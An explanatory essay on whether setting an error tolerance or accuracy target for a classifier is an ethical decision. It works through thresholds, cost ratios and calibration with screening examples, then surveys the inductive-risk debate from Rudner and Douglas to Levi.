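# Can an accuracy target for an algorithm be value-neutral?

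## How algorithms make errors and how designers trade one kind for another

A classifier is an algorithm that sorts cases into categories. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out suspicious mammograms, and banks use them to pick out payments that look fraudulent. An organisation that adopts a classifier usually sets a performance standard for it, often a minimum accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the algorithm labels correctly. Because the algorithm will get some hard cases wrong, the standard also roughly sets how many mistakes the organisation will accept. People who write about algorithms disagree about whether setting this standard is an ethical decision. Some hold that it requires an ethical assessment of how the mistakes affect people. Others regard accuracy as a neutral standard of good inference, which an engineer can adopt without taking a moral position. A third group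 wants algorithms to report only probabilities and leave every yes-or-no decision to someone else. All three groups accept the same underlying mathematics, which is set out in full below.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

A typical classifier works in two steps. It first turns the data about a case (age, blood values, the pixels of an image) into a single number, the score, which is higher the more the case resembles past cases that turned out positive. It then compares the score with a threshold. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set the label to 1 ("yes") if the score is at or above the threshold and 0 ("no") if it is below.

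The model learns to produce the score from past cases with known outcomes, which a developer supplies. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the total of a loss function, a formula that measures the model's errors. A common choice is squared error, the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A prediction of 0.9 for a patient who turns out healthy adds 0.81 to the loss, while 0.6 adds only 0.36. Training uses no threshold. Developers rarely train a model on accuracy itself, as Flores and colleagues note, largely because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and accuracy changes in jumps.

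scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for a widely used machine-learning library, keeps the two steps apart with a weather forecast. The chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, and whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. In that library the function that returns labels answers "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. The developers wrote this cut-off into the code, and their own manual warns that it suits few real uses. Its example is a model that helps physicians find tumours: a missed cancer costs far more than another diagnostic test, so the physicians may want a "yes" at a probability much lower than 0.5. In another of its examples, an insurance company's costs put the best threshold at about 0.02.

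An algorithm can flag a case it should not have flagged (a false positive) or miss one it should have flagged (a false negative). Lowering the threshold can only add people to the flagged group, so false negatives cannot rise and false positives cannot fall. With a fixed score, a designer can only trade one kind of error for the other. To reduce both at once, the designer needs a better score, which means better data or a better model.

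### A screening example

Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test for a condition that 200 of them have. An algorithm gives each person a score, and the clinic is considering a strict, a middle and a loose threshold for flagging people. A fourth option is to ignore the scores and flag no one.

| Rule | People flagged | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 198 | 100 | 98 | 98.02% |
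| Middle | 650 | 40 | 490 | 94.70% |
| Loose | 2,150 | 10 | 1,960 | 80.30% |
| Never flag | 0 | 200 | 0 | 98.00% |

The strict rule finds 100 of the 200 people who have the condition and falsely flags 1% of healthy people. The loose rule finds 190 of the 200 but falsely flags 20% of healthy people. The strict rule is the most accurate, but its 198 errors are only two fewer than the 200 made by a rule that never flags anyone. That rule finds nobody with the condition, yet it is right 98% of the time because 98% of the people in the example are healthy.

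In the table, moving from the strict rule to the middle one finds 60 more people with the condition and adds 392 false positives, about 6.5 for each additional person found. Moving from the middle rule to the loose one finds 30 more and adds 1,470 false positives, or 49 for each. The ratio rises because a useful score ranks the likeliest cases highest, so each loosening of the rule adds people who are less likely to be ill.

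The numbers are invented, but when human radiologists screen real patients, each further cancer found also takes more extra recalls than the last. In the Netherlands, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, had 21 radiologists rate their suspicion of each mammogram on a continuous scale during ordinary work, then estimated the effect of other cut-offs. The radiologists recommended a recall in 2.26% of readings. Raising that rate by one percentage point would find an estimated 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 readings, or one for about every 34 extra recall recommendations. Lowering it by one point would miss an estimated 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 readings, or one for about every 15 recommendations avoided.

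*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides a close counterpart to the table for an algorithm. The researchers ran Mirai, an open-source model that scores mammograms for the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 past screening mammograms, 864 of which came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within twelve months. They considered using the model to rule out low-scoring mammograms so that no radiologist would have to read them.

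With the threshold at 0.20, the model would have removed 75% of the reading work and ruled out 223 mammograms from women with cancer, 82 of whom radiologists had also failed to recall. At 0.05, it would have removed 36% of the work and ruled out 49 such mammograms. With the lower threshold, radiologists would therefore read 174 more mammograms from women with cancer, along with 43,919 more cancer-free mammograms, or roughly 250 per cancer. That ratio is high compared with those in the invented example, but a false positive here takes up a radiologist's reading time, whereas a false positive in ordinary screening sends a healthy woman for further tests. Ruling out every mammogram would have been 99.24% accurate. Bernstein and colleagues offer a method for comparing the two thresholds but recommend neither.

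### The threshold that minimises total cost

To choose among the rows by calculation, the clinic needs to put the two kinds of error on one scale. It can do this with the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a false negative is judged to be than a false positive. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a standard reference for the calculation, allows non-monetary costs such as wasted time or the severity of an illness.

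Take one person whose probability of having the condition is p, and count correct labels as costless. Flagging this person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Not flagging is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × cost of false positive < p × cost of false negative.

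Moving the terms in p to one side leaves p on its own, and the point where the two choices cost the same is the threshold t:

**t = cost of false positive / (cost of false positive + cost of false negative)**

Dividing top and bottom by the cost of a false positive gives t = 1 / (1 + cost ratio). *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) proves the result in this form. The threshold is 50% at a cost ratio of 1, about 9% (1/11) at 10, and about 1% (1/101) at 100. If correct labels also have costs, each error's cost in the formula becomes the cost of that error minus the cost of labelling the same case correctly.

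Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both changes nothing. Elkan points out that any table of costs for a yes-or-no decision reduces to a single free number. The calculation can also favor acting on the less likely possibility. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and a clinic that treats a missed illness as ten times worse than a false alarm will flag people with a 10% chance of being ill, even though nine in ten of them are healthy.

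Counting each false positive as one unit of cost, the four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Total cost at ratio 1 | Total cost at ratio 10 | Total cost at ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 198 | 1,098 | 10,098 |
| Middle | 530 | 890 | 4,490 |
| Loose | 1,970 | 2,060 | 2,960 |
| Never flag | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Suppose a missed case counts as r times as bad as a false alarm. The strict rule then has the lowest weighted total of errors when r is 1, the middle rule when r is 10 and the loose rule when r is 100. The strict and middle rules tie when 100r + 98 = 40r + 490, which gives an r of about 6.5. The middle and loose rules tie when 40r + 490 = 10r + 1,960, which gives an r of exactly 49. These values match the earlier figures for how many extra false alarms each looser rule produces per additional case caught. Never flagging anyone has the lowest total only when r is below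 0.98, which means counting a missed case as at least slightly less bad than a false alarm.

The formula gives the same answers. The middle rule flags 452 people whom the strict rule does not, and 60 of them, or 13.3%, have the condition. A threshold of 13.3% is right for a ratio of about 6.5. The loose rule flags another 1,500 people, of whom 30, or 2%, have the condition, and a 2% threshold matches a ratio of 49.

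The clinic example makes two simplifications. The clinic applies one ratio to everybody, though a false alarm or a missed diagnosis may hurt some patients more than others, just as the cost of a missed fraud in Elkan's card example depends on the size of the payment. The clinic also decides about each person separately. If it had only 300 follow-up appointments, it would give them to the 300 people with the highest scores, and the number of appointments would determine the cut-off. Flores and colleagues treat such fixed quotas as a separate class of problem with its own performance measures.

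### What the formula needs from the probabilities

The derivation treats p as a trustworthy probability, so the model must be calibrated. For example, about 10% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 10% must turn out positive. Many models are not calibrated when training ends. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, cite earlier findings that modern neural networks tend to be over-confident, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, while boosted trees, another popular type of model, tend to be under-confident.

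Miscalibration can eliminate the benefit of a well-chosen threshold. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees* gives a medical example with a cost ratio of 2, which sets the threshold at one third. One group of patients has a true probability of 0.40, so the clinic should flag them. An over-confident model estimates 0.229 for the same group, so the clinic doesn't flag them and loses the 17.4% saving in expected cost that the better threshold would have brought.

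The developer can repair this in two ways. One is to recalibrate the model, using fresh data to map its reported probabilities onto observed frequencies, and then apply the formula. The other is to leave the model as it is and move the threshold to the reported probability that corresponds to the right true frequency. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the two work equally well as long as higher reported probabilities never go with lower true frequencies. Recalibration has a practical advantage if the costs may change later. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) stresses that a user of a calibrated model knows where to move the threshold when the cost ratio changes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) accordingly recommends that developers of medical models always report a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness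 that takes the costs of errors into account.

Even a calibrated model can mislead about individuals. As Brom and Weigang (2026) insist in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calibration is a property of groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single one. Suppose a model gives 100 people a 10% risk, and a better model would have given 50 of them 2% and the other 50 18%. The average is still 10%, so the first model is calibrated. But if the clinic counts a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, it flags all 100, including the 50 at 2% whom it would have done better to leave alone. Moving the threshold can't separate the two halves, because the first model gives everyone the same score.

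Designers can also trade one kind of error for another before applying a threshold. They can write the cost ratio into the loss function, so that a missed positive weighs ten times as much as a false positive during training, or they can change the mix of the training data. Elkan worked out the correct adjustment for the second method. To make a learner that normally uses a threshold of 0.5 behave as if it used 1/11, the designer can keep one in ten negative examples or give each negative a tenth of its usual weight. But Elkan advised against relying on this adjustment with the standard learning methods of the time, and recommended training on the data as they stand and applying the threshold afterwards. All of these methods use the cost ratio.

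Two people who accept the same calibrated probabilities and a cost ratio of 10 will choose the middle rule from the table, whatever their philosophy. But the calculation does not supply the ratio. "Which error is worse is not a statistical question," Brom and Weigang write, and they want it decided together with whoever is accountable for the process. A designer may also pick a rule without thinking of any ratio. Someone who picks the strict rule because it has the highest accuracy has still picked the rule with the lowest cost for ratios between 0.98 and about 6.5, and how to interpret that fact is a philosophical question.

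### Values in the choice of a row

Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of value. An epistemic value is a quality that people prize because it indicates or promotes truth. For scientific theories, Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A non-epistemic value is an ethical, social, political or practical good, such as safety, liberty or low cost. In the screening example, calibration is an epistemic value, while the health of the 200, the distress of people who get a false alarm and the clinic's budget are non-epistemic concerns.

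The value-free ideal is the view that only epistemic values should influence which conclusions people draw from evidence. As Sterkenburg explains in *Values in Machine Learning*, the ideal concerns inference, the step from data to conclusion. Its defenders accept that ethics and politics may decide which diseases get research money, or what a researcher may do to a volunteer. Matthew Brown, a critic of the ideal, reports a near consensus among philosophers who specialise in the subject that it is untenable. But Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, defend value freedom as worth pursuing, and Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, thinks that some formulations could survive the objections, though he doubts that the concept is the most fruitful guide for future debate. The near consensus is about science in general, and does not settle what follows for a threshold in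 a piece of software.

Part of the trouble is that people call any choice that involves non-epistemic values "value-laden" without saying how it involves them. In *On "Value-Laden" Science*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2021) distinguished four ways a value can relate to a choice. It can cause the choice, or be a good that the choice affects. It can also be a motivating reason, which moved the person who chose, or a justifying reason, which counts in favour of the choice whether or not it moved anybody. The motivating and justifying reasons for a choice can differ. In an example of Ward's that Sterkenburg retells, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes to expand care benefits for the elderly. The politician's motive is profit, but the needs of the elderly may still justify the vote.

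The causal relations hold for every row of the table. Some non-epistemic value influences the clinic's choice of any row, if only because the clinic started screening to protect people's health. Every row also affects things people value, since the strict rule leaves 100 ill people undetected and the loose rule alarms 1,960 healthy ones. Ward regards such causal claims as trivial where errors have practical consequences, and Sterkenburg agrees in the case of machine learning. Nobody who calls accuracy a neutral standard means to deny that errors affect people. Sterkenburg adds that engineers make the choices, so calling an algorithm value-laden is shorthand for a claim about the people who designed it.

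That leaves the designer's reasons for the choice, and these can include very different motives. One designer may choose the middle rule out of concern for patients, another because a manager asked for it. A claim that ethics *must* come into the choice therefore cannot rest on a particular engineer's motives. This is why Ward reads the argument from inductive risk, which starts from the harm that a mistaken conclusion can do, as the claim that scientists need non-epistemic values to justify choices of this kind.

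Some defenders of the value-free ideal reply that a scientist whom the evidence leaves undecided could always choose at random. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, considers this reply under each of the four senses. If the clinic drew its row from a hat, the choice would affect patients exactly as before, though no non-epistemic value need have led the clinic to that particular row. But the clinic would have no justification for the row, because drawing lots means giving up on justifying the result. A clinic that wants to be able to defend its threshold to a patient it missed therefore needs another way to choose it.

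The views differ on whether an institution needs an ethical reason to choose a row of the table. It might only have to point to the accuracy column. It might cite its budget, which is a non-epistemic reason but not obviously an ethical one. Or it might have to explain why finding 60 more people who are ill does or does not justify 392 false alarms.

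## The view that an error tolerance is an ethical judgement

One answer is that the clinic needs an ethical reason. An error tolerance is the number and mix of errors that a designer or user accepts. On this view, nobody can justify a tolerance without judging how bad the errors are for the people they affect. Philosophers first made this argument about scientists and later applied it to software.

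Defenders of the view may be making one or more of three claims: that an error tolerance has ethical effects, that it needs an ethical reason, or that designers consciously make an ethical judgement when they set it. Each claim needs different support. The first is hardly disputed, as the clinic's choice showed. Philosophers mainly disagree about the second. The third is a psychological claim, which a philosophical argument alone can't settle.

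### Rudner's argument

The best-known statement of the argument is the philosopher Richard Rudner's paper *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) ("qua" means "as"). Rudner first set aside other writers' weaker arguments that having science at all reflects a value, that scientists choose problems according to their values, and that scientists are human beings who can't shed their preferences. He thought there was some force in the usual replies that the decision to study a disease comes before the study and isn't part of its method, and that personal bias is a fault a good scientist tries to reduce. He wanted to find a value judgement inside the method that even a perfect scientist would have to make.

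His argument runs as follows.

1. A scientist, as a scientist, accepts or rejects hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So a scientist, as a scientist, makes value judgements.

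Rudner illustrated the fourth step with two hypotheses from factory quality control. One is that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and the other is that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake there could kill people.

The threshold formula from the screening example gives the level of certainty each case requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling a lethal batch of the drug is 1,000 times as bad as destroying a safe one. The factory should then destroy any batch with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being lethal, so it must be about 99.9% sure that a batch is safe before selling it. If shipping defective buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping sound ones, it is enough to be 80% sure that the buckles are sound.

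Rudner also put the point in statistical terms. Before testing a hypothesis, a researcher picks a significance level, which limits how often the test will report an effect that does not exist. According to a textbook Rudner quoted, the common levels are 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and "there is nothing sacred about these three values." He took a 5% level to mean being wrong one time in twenty, but the 5% applies only when there is no effect to find. The clinic's strict rule, for example, falsely flags only 1% of healthy people, but 98 of the 198 people it flags are healthy. Rudner's argument still holds despite this mistake, because someone has to choose the level.

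Critics of the first premise argue that scientists should report probabilities without accepting any hypothesis. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. The premise is easier to defend for software that issues labels. A clinic that acts on the label "healthy" accepts the hypothesis that the patient is healthy, and whoever set the threshold decided beforehand how much evidence that label would require.

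The fourth premise is harder to assess. Rudner introduced it with the word "obviously" and supported it mainly with examples. These show that the required evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be. But the buckle factory might care only about refunds, which would give it a financial reason for its tolerance. The drug factory's mistakes kill people, and it is much harder to see how a purely financial reason could justify its standard. So the argument supports the claim that a tolerance needs some non-epistemic reason, and that this reason has to be ethical when the errors do serious harm to people.

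Rudner offered what he called a rational reconstruction, an account of what scientific method involves when spelled out. He did not claim that scientists consciously make these judgements, and he left their psychology to empirical research. Before the first atomic bomb test, Manhattan Project scientists needed to be confident that the explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wanted to know what probability they had demanded, and whether they had ever consciously framed the question that way.

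Rudner worried that scientists might be making value judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", which he wrote would leave an essential part of their method "scientifically out of control". He proposed that objectivity should include being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains and which ones it ought to contain. He thought this would eventually require a science of ethics, which he expected to take generations, but that scientists could start by noticing the judgements they make. He acknowledged that several people had made similar points, including C. West Churchman, who had published on the subject in 1948.

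### What Douglas added

In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel gave the danger of such mistakes its present name, inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived the argument in a 2000 paper, "Inductive Risk and Values in Science", and developed it in a 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. Rudner had placed the value judgement at the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis, but Douglas argued that scientists also face inductive risk at many earlier points.

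One of her main cases was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer in laboratory rats. The researchers had to choose a significance level, as in Rudner's account. Before that, pathologists had to decide which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and others who examined the same slides in later years reported different numbers. Afterwards, someone had to estimate the danger to people, who are exposed to much lower doses than the rats were. One kind of model assumes a safe dose below which dioxins cause no cancer, while another assumes that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears.

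Each of these decisions favours one kind of error. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy makes dioxins look safer and may leave people unprotected. Researchers make several such choices before a regulator receives the final result. Similarly, a developer who trains a classifier on slides that pathologists have labelled adopts their decisions about the doubtful ones.

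Douglas also gave a different reason why scientists must consider harm. People are generally responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. They are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. Douglas held that scientists have the same duties as everyone else, and that their authority as experts makes it more important that they fulfil them. Unlike Rudner's argument, hers therefore implies that scientists *ought* to think consciously about the harm their errors may do, though it is not evidence that they do.

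### Whether the argument is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, Brown and Stegenga test whether Douglas's argument is valid, using the philosopher Joyce Havstad's 2022 reconstruction of it. Havstad had shown that Douglas's argument differs from Rudner's, and that Rudner's is weaker because its premises are harder to defend.

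Havstad's version of the argument has a small gap. Its first half concludes that it is false that scientists ought *not* to consider the predictable consequences of error. Its second half assumes that they *ought* to consider them, which does not follow. Brown and Stegenga give the example of a woman who is free to go diving in the Maldives. It is false that she ought not to go, but that doesn't mean she ought to. Unless the gap is filled, the argument would show only that scientists may consider the consequences of error, not that it would be wrong to ignore them.

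They close the gap by changing the first premise. The repaired argument, slightly shortened, goes like this.

1. If scientists had no duty to consider the predictable consequences of error, they would not be responsible for their actions as scientists.
2. If they were not responsible for those actions, they would not have the same moral responsibilities as the rest of us.
3. They do have the same moral responsibilities as the rest of us.
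4. So they have a duty to consider the predictable consequences of error.
5. Where this duty requires them to weigh non-epistemic consequences, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.
6. In the cases that Douglas discusses, errors have clear non-epistemic consequences.
7. So in those cases, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.

This version is valid, and Brown and Stegenga believe its premises are true. They still disagree about the value-free ideal, because Stegenga defends a version of it that he considers immune to the argument. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks philosophers trust the argument too much, because Douglas and others have not refuted two of the main objections to it, by Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi.

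If we replace "scientists" with "software designers", the premises look about as plausible as before. Like scientists, designers have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else. But a duty to consider the consequences of error does not require designers to set the tolerance themselves. A programmer could think carefully about missed tumours and conclude that the hospital should choose the threshold.

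The argument covers only errors with foreseeable non-epistemic consequences. Havstad worries that if nearly every decision to accept a hypothesis carries inductive risk, pointing to the risk does little to pick out the decisions that need ethical discussion. The philosopher P. D. Magnus singled this out as the strongest of several worries in the blog post *the scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016). The restriction to foreseeable consequences partly answers it by removing cases where nobody could foresee any harm, but most of medicine, lending and criminal justice remains.

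The mathematics can narrow the choice of rule further. In the screening example, a doctor who puts the cost ratio at 10 and one who puts it at 40 disagree about ethics, but the middle rule has the lowest total cost at both ratios. They have to settle their disagreement only if it changes which rule they would choose.

### Designers with different values

In 2011 Felicitas Kraemer, Kees van Overveld and Martin Peterson made this case directly about software. They proposed that an algorithm contains an essential value judgement if designers who hold different values would, other things being equal, have a rational reason to design it differently. A program that puts words in alphabetical order contains no such judgement, because there is only one correct output. Nor does a program that ranks options by criteria its user supplies. It prints recommendations, but designers with different values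 could write it in the same way.

Their main example of an algorithm that does pass comes from heart scans. To diagnose various heart conditions, doctors need to know how much blood the heart holds at different moments of a beat. Blood looks lighter than muscle on a magnetic resonance scan, so a program can measure it by counting the pixels above a brightness threshold. But the scan is noisy and the border between light and dark is blurred, so the program finds less blood when the threshold is higher. The choice of threshold can therefore change the diagnosis, though only in borderline cases. Kraemer and colleagues argue that the correct threshold can't be derived from first principles, and report that engineers usually pick a value that seems reasonable.

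The engineer may also not know whether the threshold makes false positives or false negatives more likely in the diagnosis. Developers often reuse image-processing components from earlier projects, and the specifications typically leave out how cautious the thresholds are. The same component can meet its specification in two medical systems but lead to more false positives in one and more false negatives in the other.

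Different users may prefer different errors. A doctor treating a patient will usually prefer a false positive to a false negative, because a missed disease goes untreated. A scientist gathering statistics may prefer the opposite, because later research will build on the findings. Kraemer and colleagues connect the doctor's preference with Kantian ethics, which emphasises protecting each individual, and the scientist's with utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest overall good. The connection is loose, since a utilitarian who thinks a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm will share the doctor's preference. But the argument depends only on the claim that designers can reasonably weigh the two errors differently.

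The test shows that a designer's values can be a reason for choosing one threshold over another, but not that the reason must be ethical, because Kraemer and colleagues count any view about what is good, bad or desirable as a value judgement. A manager who wants low electricity bills and one who wants a comfortable office have reason to set a motion sensor differently, and neither has to think about ethics. The case for an ethical reason is stronger in the heart example, because the errors can harm patients.

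Kraemer and colleagues also hold that there is no objective fact about which error is worse. Their argument doesn't need this claim, because even if there were such a fact, it would be about which harm matters more, and a designer couldn't learn it from the scans.

### Values inside the training

In 2021, Koray Karaca looked for values at an earlier point, in cost-sensitive training, where the developer writes the cost ratio into the loss function. Karaca's main example is a bank that trains a classifier on the records of past borrowers to decide who gets a loan. The bank can mistakenly refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone who defaults. How it weighs these mistakes depends on whether it cares more about taking chances or about financial security. The developer can't learn which to prefer from the records, and so has to find out how much risk the bank is willing to bear.

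Suppose one bank counts a default as four times as bad as a lost customer, and another counts it as nine times as bad. By the threshold formula, the first should refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 20%, and the second should refuse those above 10%. An applicant with a 15% chance would get a loan from the first bank but not the second, even if both banks had the same records and made the same estimate. If the banks use these weightings in training, the same data will also produce models with different parameters.

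But developers can follow Elkan's advice and leave the costs out of the training. They then have to use the cost ratio to set the threshold, because the bank still needs a yes or a no. Karaca's argument therefore better supports the claim that developers must take the costs into account somewhere than the claim that they must do so during training.

The argument also has little to do with ethics in the bank example. Karaca counts financial security and financial risk-taking as social values, but a bank could justify its cost ratio by expected profit alone. An applicant may object to this on ethical grounds, but the bank could train the algorithm just as well without answering the objection. Karaca's other example, cancer classification, comes closer to showing that an ethical reason is needed, because the developer weights a missed cancer much more heavily to protect patients.

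Karaca thinks that part of the process is free of social values. To measure how well a model performs, a developer compares its labels with the correct ones in a set of test cases, and Karaca regards this comparison as purely epistemic. Social values are involved again when someone decides whether the performance is adequate for the intended use. On this account, a developer can measure that a classifier is 94.7% accurate without making a value judgement, but deciding whether that is good enough requires one.

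### Choices before and after the threshold

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) applies the argument to the whole design process. His main case is software such as COMPAS that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers have to decide which population's records to use, which facts about a person to include, how to measure performance, and how much of the model's workings to reveal. They also have to choose between definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy all at once. Biddle argues that these decisions involve trade-offs that reflect values, and that many of them seriously affect people's lives, sometimes worse for some groups than for others.

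That is good evidence of ethical effects, and it shows that the threshold is only one of the places where a developer influences the errors. But "reflect values" doesn't specify how the values relate to the decisions. In Ward's terms, a value might have caused the decision, motivated the developer or justified the result. To show that every decision needs an ethical reason, one has to examine the effects of each decision's errors.

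Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* gives an example of how early such a decision can arise. Researchers who studied racial bias in American police stops had records in which the officer had noted the race of the person stopped. They thought that this might introduce errors, and suggested asking the person or having someone else judge from a driver's licence photograph. These methods could give different answers for the same driver, so the same classifier's measured accuracy could depend on which one is used. Sullivan argues that choosing between the methods involves social and political views about race.

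Sullivan also applies the argument to what researchers conclude from a finished model. One model distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Another uses much the same technique to predict from photographs of faces whether people are gay, and its makers offered it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Sullivan thinks researchers should demand more evidence before accepting what the second model seems to show, because people have used earlier theories about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics.

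The two examples differ in prior evidence as well as in potential harm. Doctors already have good evidence that a melanoma's appearance matters for diagnosis, while the supposed link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Even a researcher who cared only about truth would therefore want more evidence for the sexual orientation model. The harm could raise the standard further, but the two examples do not show by how much.

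In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti groups all these design decisions as canons of inference, meaning rules or standards for drawing conclusions from evidence. Many models can fit the same past cases, so developers need further rules to narrow the choice. Ratti counts everything from the selection of data to the measure of performance as a canon. On this account, a developer who chooses a performance measure takes a position on how important it is to reduce false positives or false negatives.

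But a design decision can shape a model without raising much of an ethical question. Ratti describes a classifier from 2002 that finds the places in DNA where a cell begins to copy a gene. Its developers left out the examples from human chromosome 22 and did not explain why. The omission affected what the classifier learned, but it is hard to see whom it could have harmed. Ratti himself says that the values behind such decisions may be technical, social, moral or political. Calling a performance measure a canon therefore does not establish which of these kinds of reason is needed to justify it.

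Ratti's own concern is that every prediction from past cases assumes the future will resemble the past. Ratti argues that this assumption becomes ethically troubling when the predictions are about people, who can look back on their past and decide to live differently. The objection would apply even to a program that made very few mistakes, so setting a better error tolerance could not resolve it. Ratti thinks that in some settings it may be right to avoid machine learning altogether.

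### Tolerances that nobody consciously chose

The engineers who pick a brightness that seems reasonable don't appear to be making a conscious ethical judgement. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, discusses several similar cases, in which people apply conventions without thinking about them or rely on instruments and algorithms whose workings they can't see. These cases look like counterexamples to the argument from inductive risk if its conclusion is that each of these people makes a personal value judgement.

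Magnus replies that the values may belong to an institution, or to whoever established the convention, rather than to the person who draws the conclusion. A researcher who uses the 5% significance level out of habit relies on a tolerance for error that other people chose long ago.

The reply works less well for some software. A developer who relies on scikit-learn's default threshold of 0.5 may never have chosen it. The people who wrote the library did choose it, but they could not have been thinking about any particular hospital. If a hospital uses this default to look for tumours, quite possibly nobody has ever judged how bad its missed tumours would be.

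So the claim that designers always make a conscious ethical judgement is probably false. That doesn't affect the claim that a tolerance needs an ethical reason, because the hospital can owe its patients a justification that nobody has worked out. Rudner was describing such cases when he wrote of a method that is out of control. None of these authors surveyed designers, though, and their arguments don't show how common such cases are.

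### Office lights and self-driving cars

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no interest in profit or fame could build a value-free algorithm. The question covers only algorithms that work on real data and affect real people. Because this engineer has no improper motives, any values that remain in the algorithm must come from the task itself.

Johnson updates Rudner's buckle example by comparing trouser belts with seat belts, then gives an example from machine learning. Suppose an engineer is building a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes in images. An accuracy of 75% would be inconvenient but acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but the engineer should demand near perfection if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians. Johnson concludes that aiming for accuracy is not enough, because "there's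 no such thing as accuracy neat". Someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and Johnson argues that this requires judging the ethical consequences of being wrong.

The example is a strong argument that an error tolerance needs a non-epistemic reason, because the task is the same in both cases. Both programs look for human shapes, and they could even be the same program with the same test results. If the task and the evidence settled how much error to tolerate, the tolerance would be the same for the lights and the car. The difference must come from the consequences of a mistake.

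For the lights, that reason can be convenience or the electricity bill, and it would be a stretch to call either ethical. The car's manufacturer might set its standard by the expected cost of lawsuits. That would explain the choice but not justify it to a pedestrian, who could fairly ask why the company had accepted that level of danger to other people. Johnson's example therefore supports the need for an ethical reason when errors put people at risk, but gives much less support to the broader claim that decisions about error are always ethical.

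It also matters which errors the engineer tolerates. If few of the camera's images contain a pedestrian, a program that never reports one would be highly accurate, like the clinic's rule of never flagging anyone, but it would miss every person in the road. So the engineer needs a separate limit on false negatives. False positives can also cause accidents, for example when a car brakes for a shadow.

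Johnson also adapts Douglas's point that scientists have to be careful partly because other people rely on what they say. Software can make far more judgements than any single scientist and reach far more people. A tolerance that would be a minor decision in one laboratory may affect thousands of patients or drivers when a company builds it into a product, so designers have more reason to think about its effects in advance.

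Johnson argues separately against dividing values neatly into epistemic and non-epistemic ones, but the comparison between the lights and the car does not depend on that argument. Johnson does assume that the engineer has to look at the consequences to decide how much error is acceptable. In 1960, Isaac Levi had already denied this about scientists, replying to Rudner that their commitment to standards of inference can settle how much risk of error to take. An engineer who made the same argument about software would have to explain how one such standard could suit both a light switch and a car.

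## The view that accuracy is a neutral standard

An engineer could answer that the light switch and the car need the same standard of inference. In both cases the engineer tests the program on a set of images and concludes, say, that it labels 95% of them correctly. The evidence for that conclusion is equally good however the program is later used. The two cases differ only in the decision to use the program. On this view, the engineer can reach the conclusion by professional standards alone, and ethics matters only when somebody decides how to act on it.

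Isaac Levi drew this distinction for science in his 1960 reply to Rudner, which he republished in a collection as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984). Levi wanted to keep two assumptions that other philosophers thought were incompatible: that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and that the canons of inference forbid them to let their preferences, temperament or values affect how they assess an inference. Rudner had kept the first assumption and given up the second, while Richard Jeffrey and others kept the second by denying that scientists need to accept hypotheses.

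Levi claimed only that a scientist who has committed to the canons "need make no further value judgments". The commitment itself may well be a value judgement. Somebody has to set the minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but it doesn't follow that the choice must depend on the scientist's own values or an employer's. An auditor can likewise apply the accounting rules to a company's books without asking whether the company deserves to do well.

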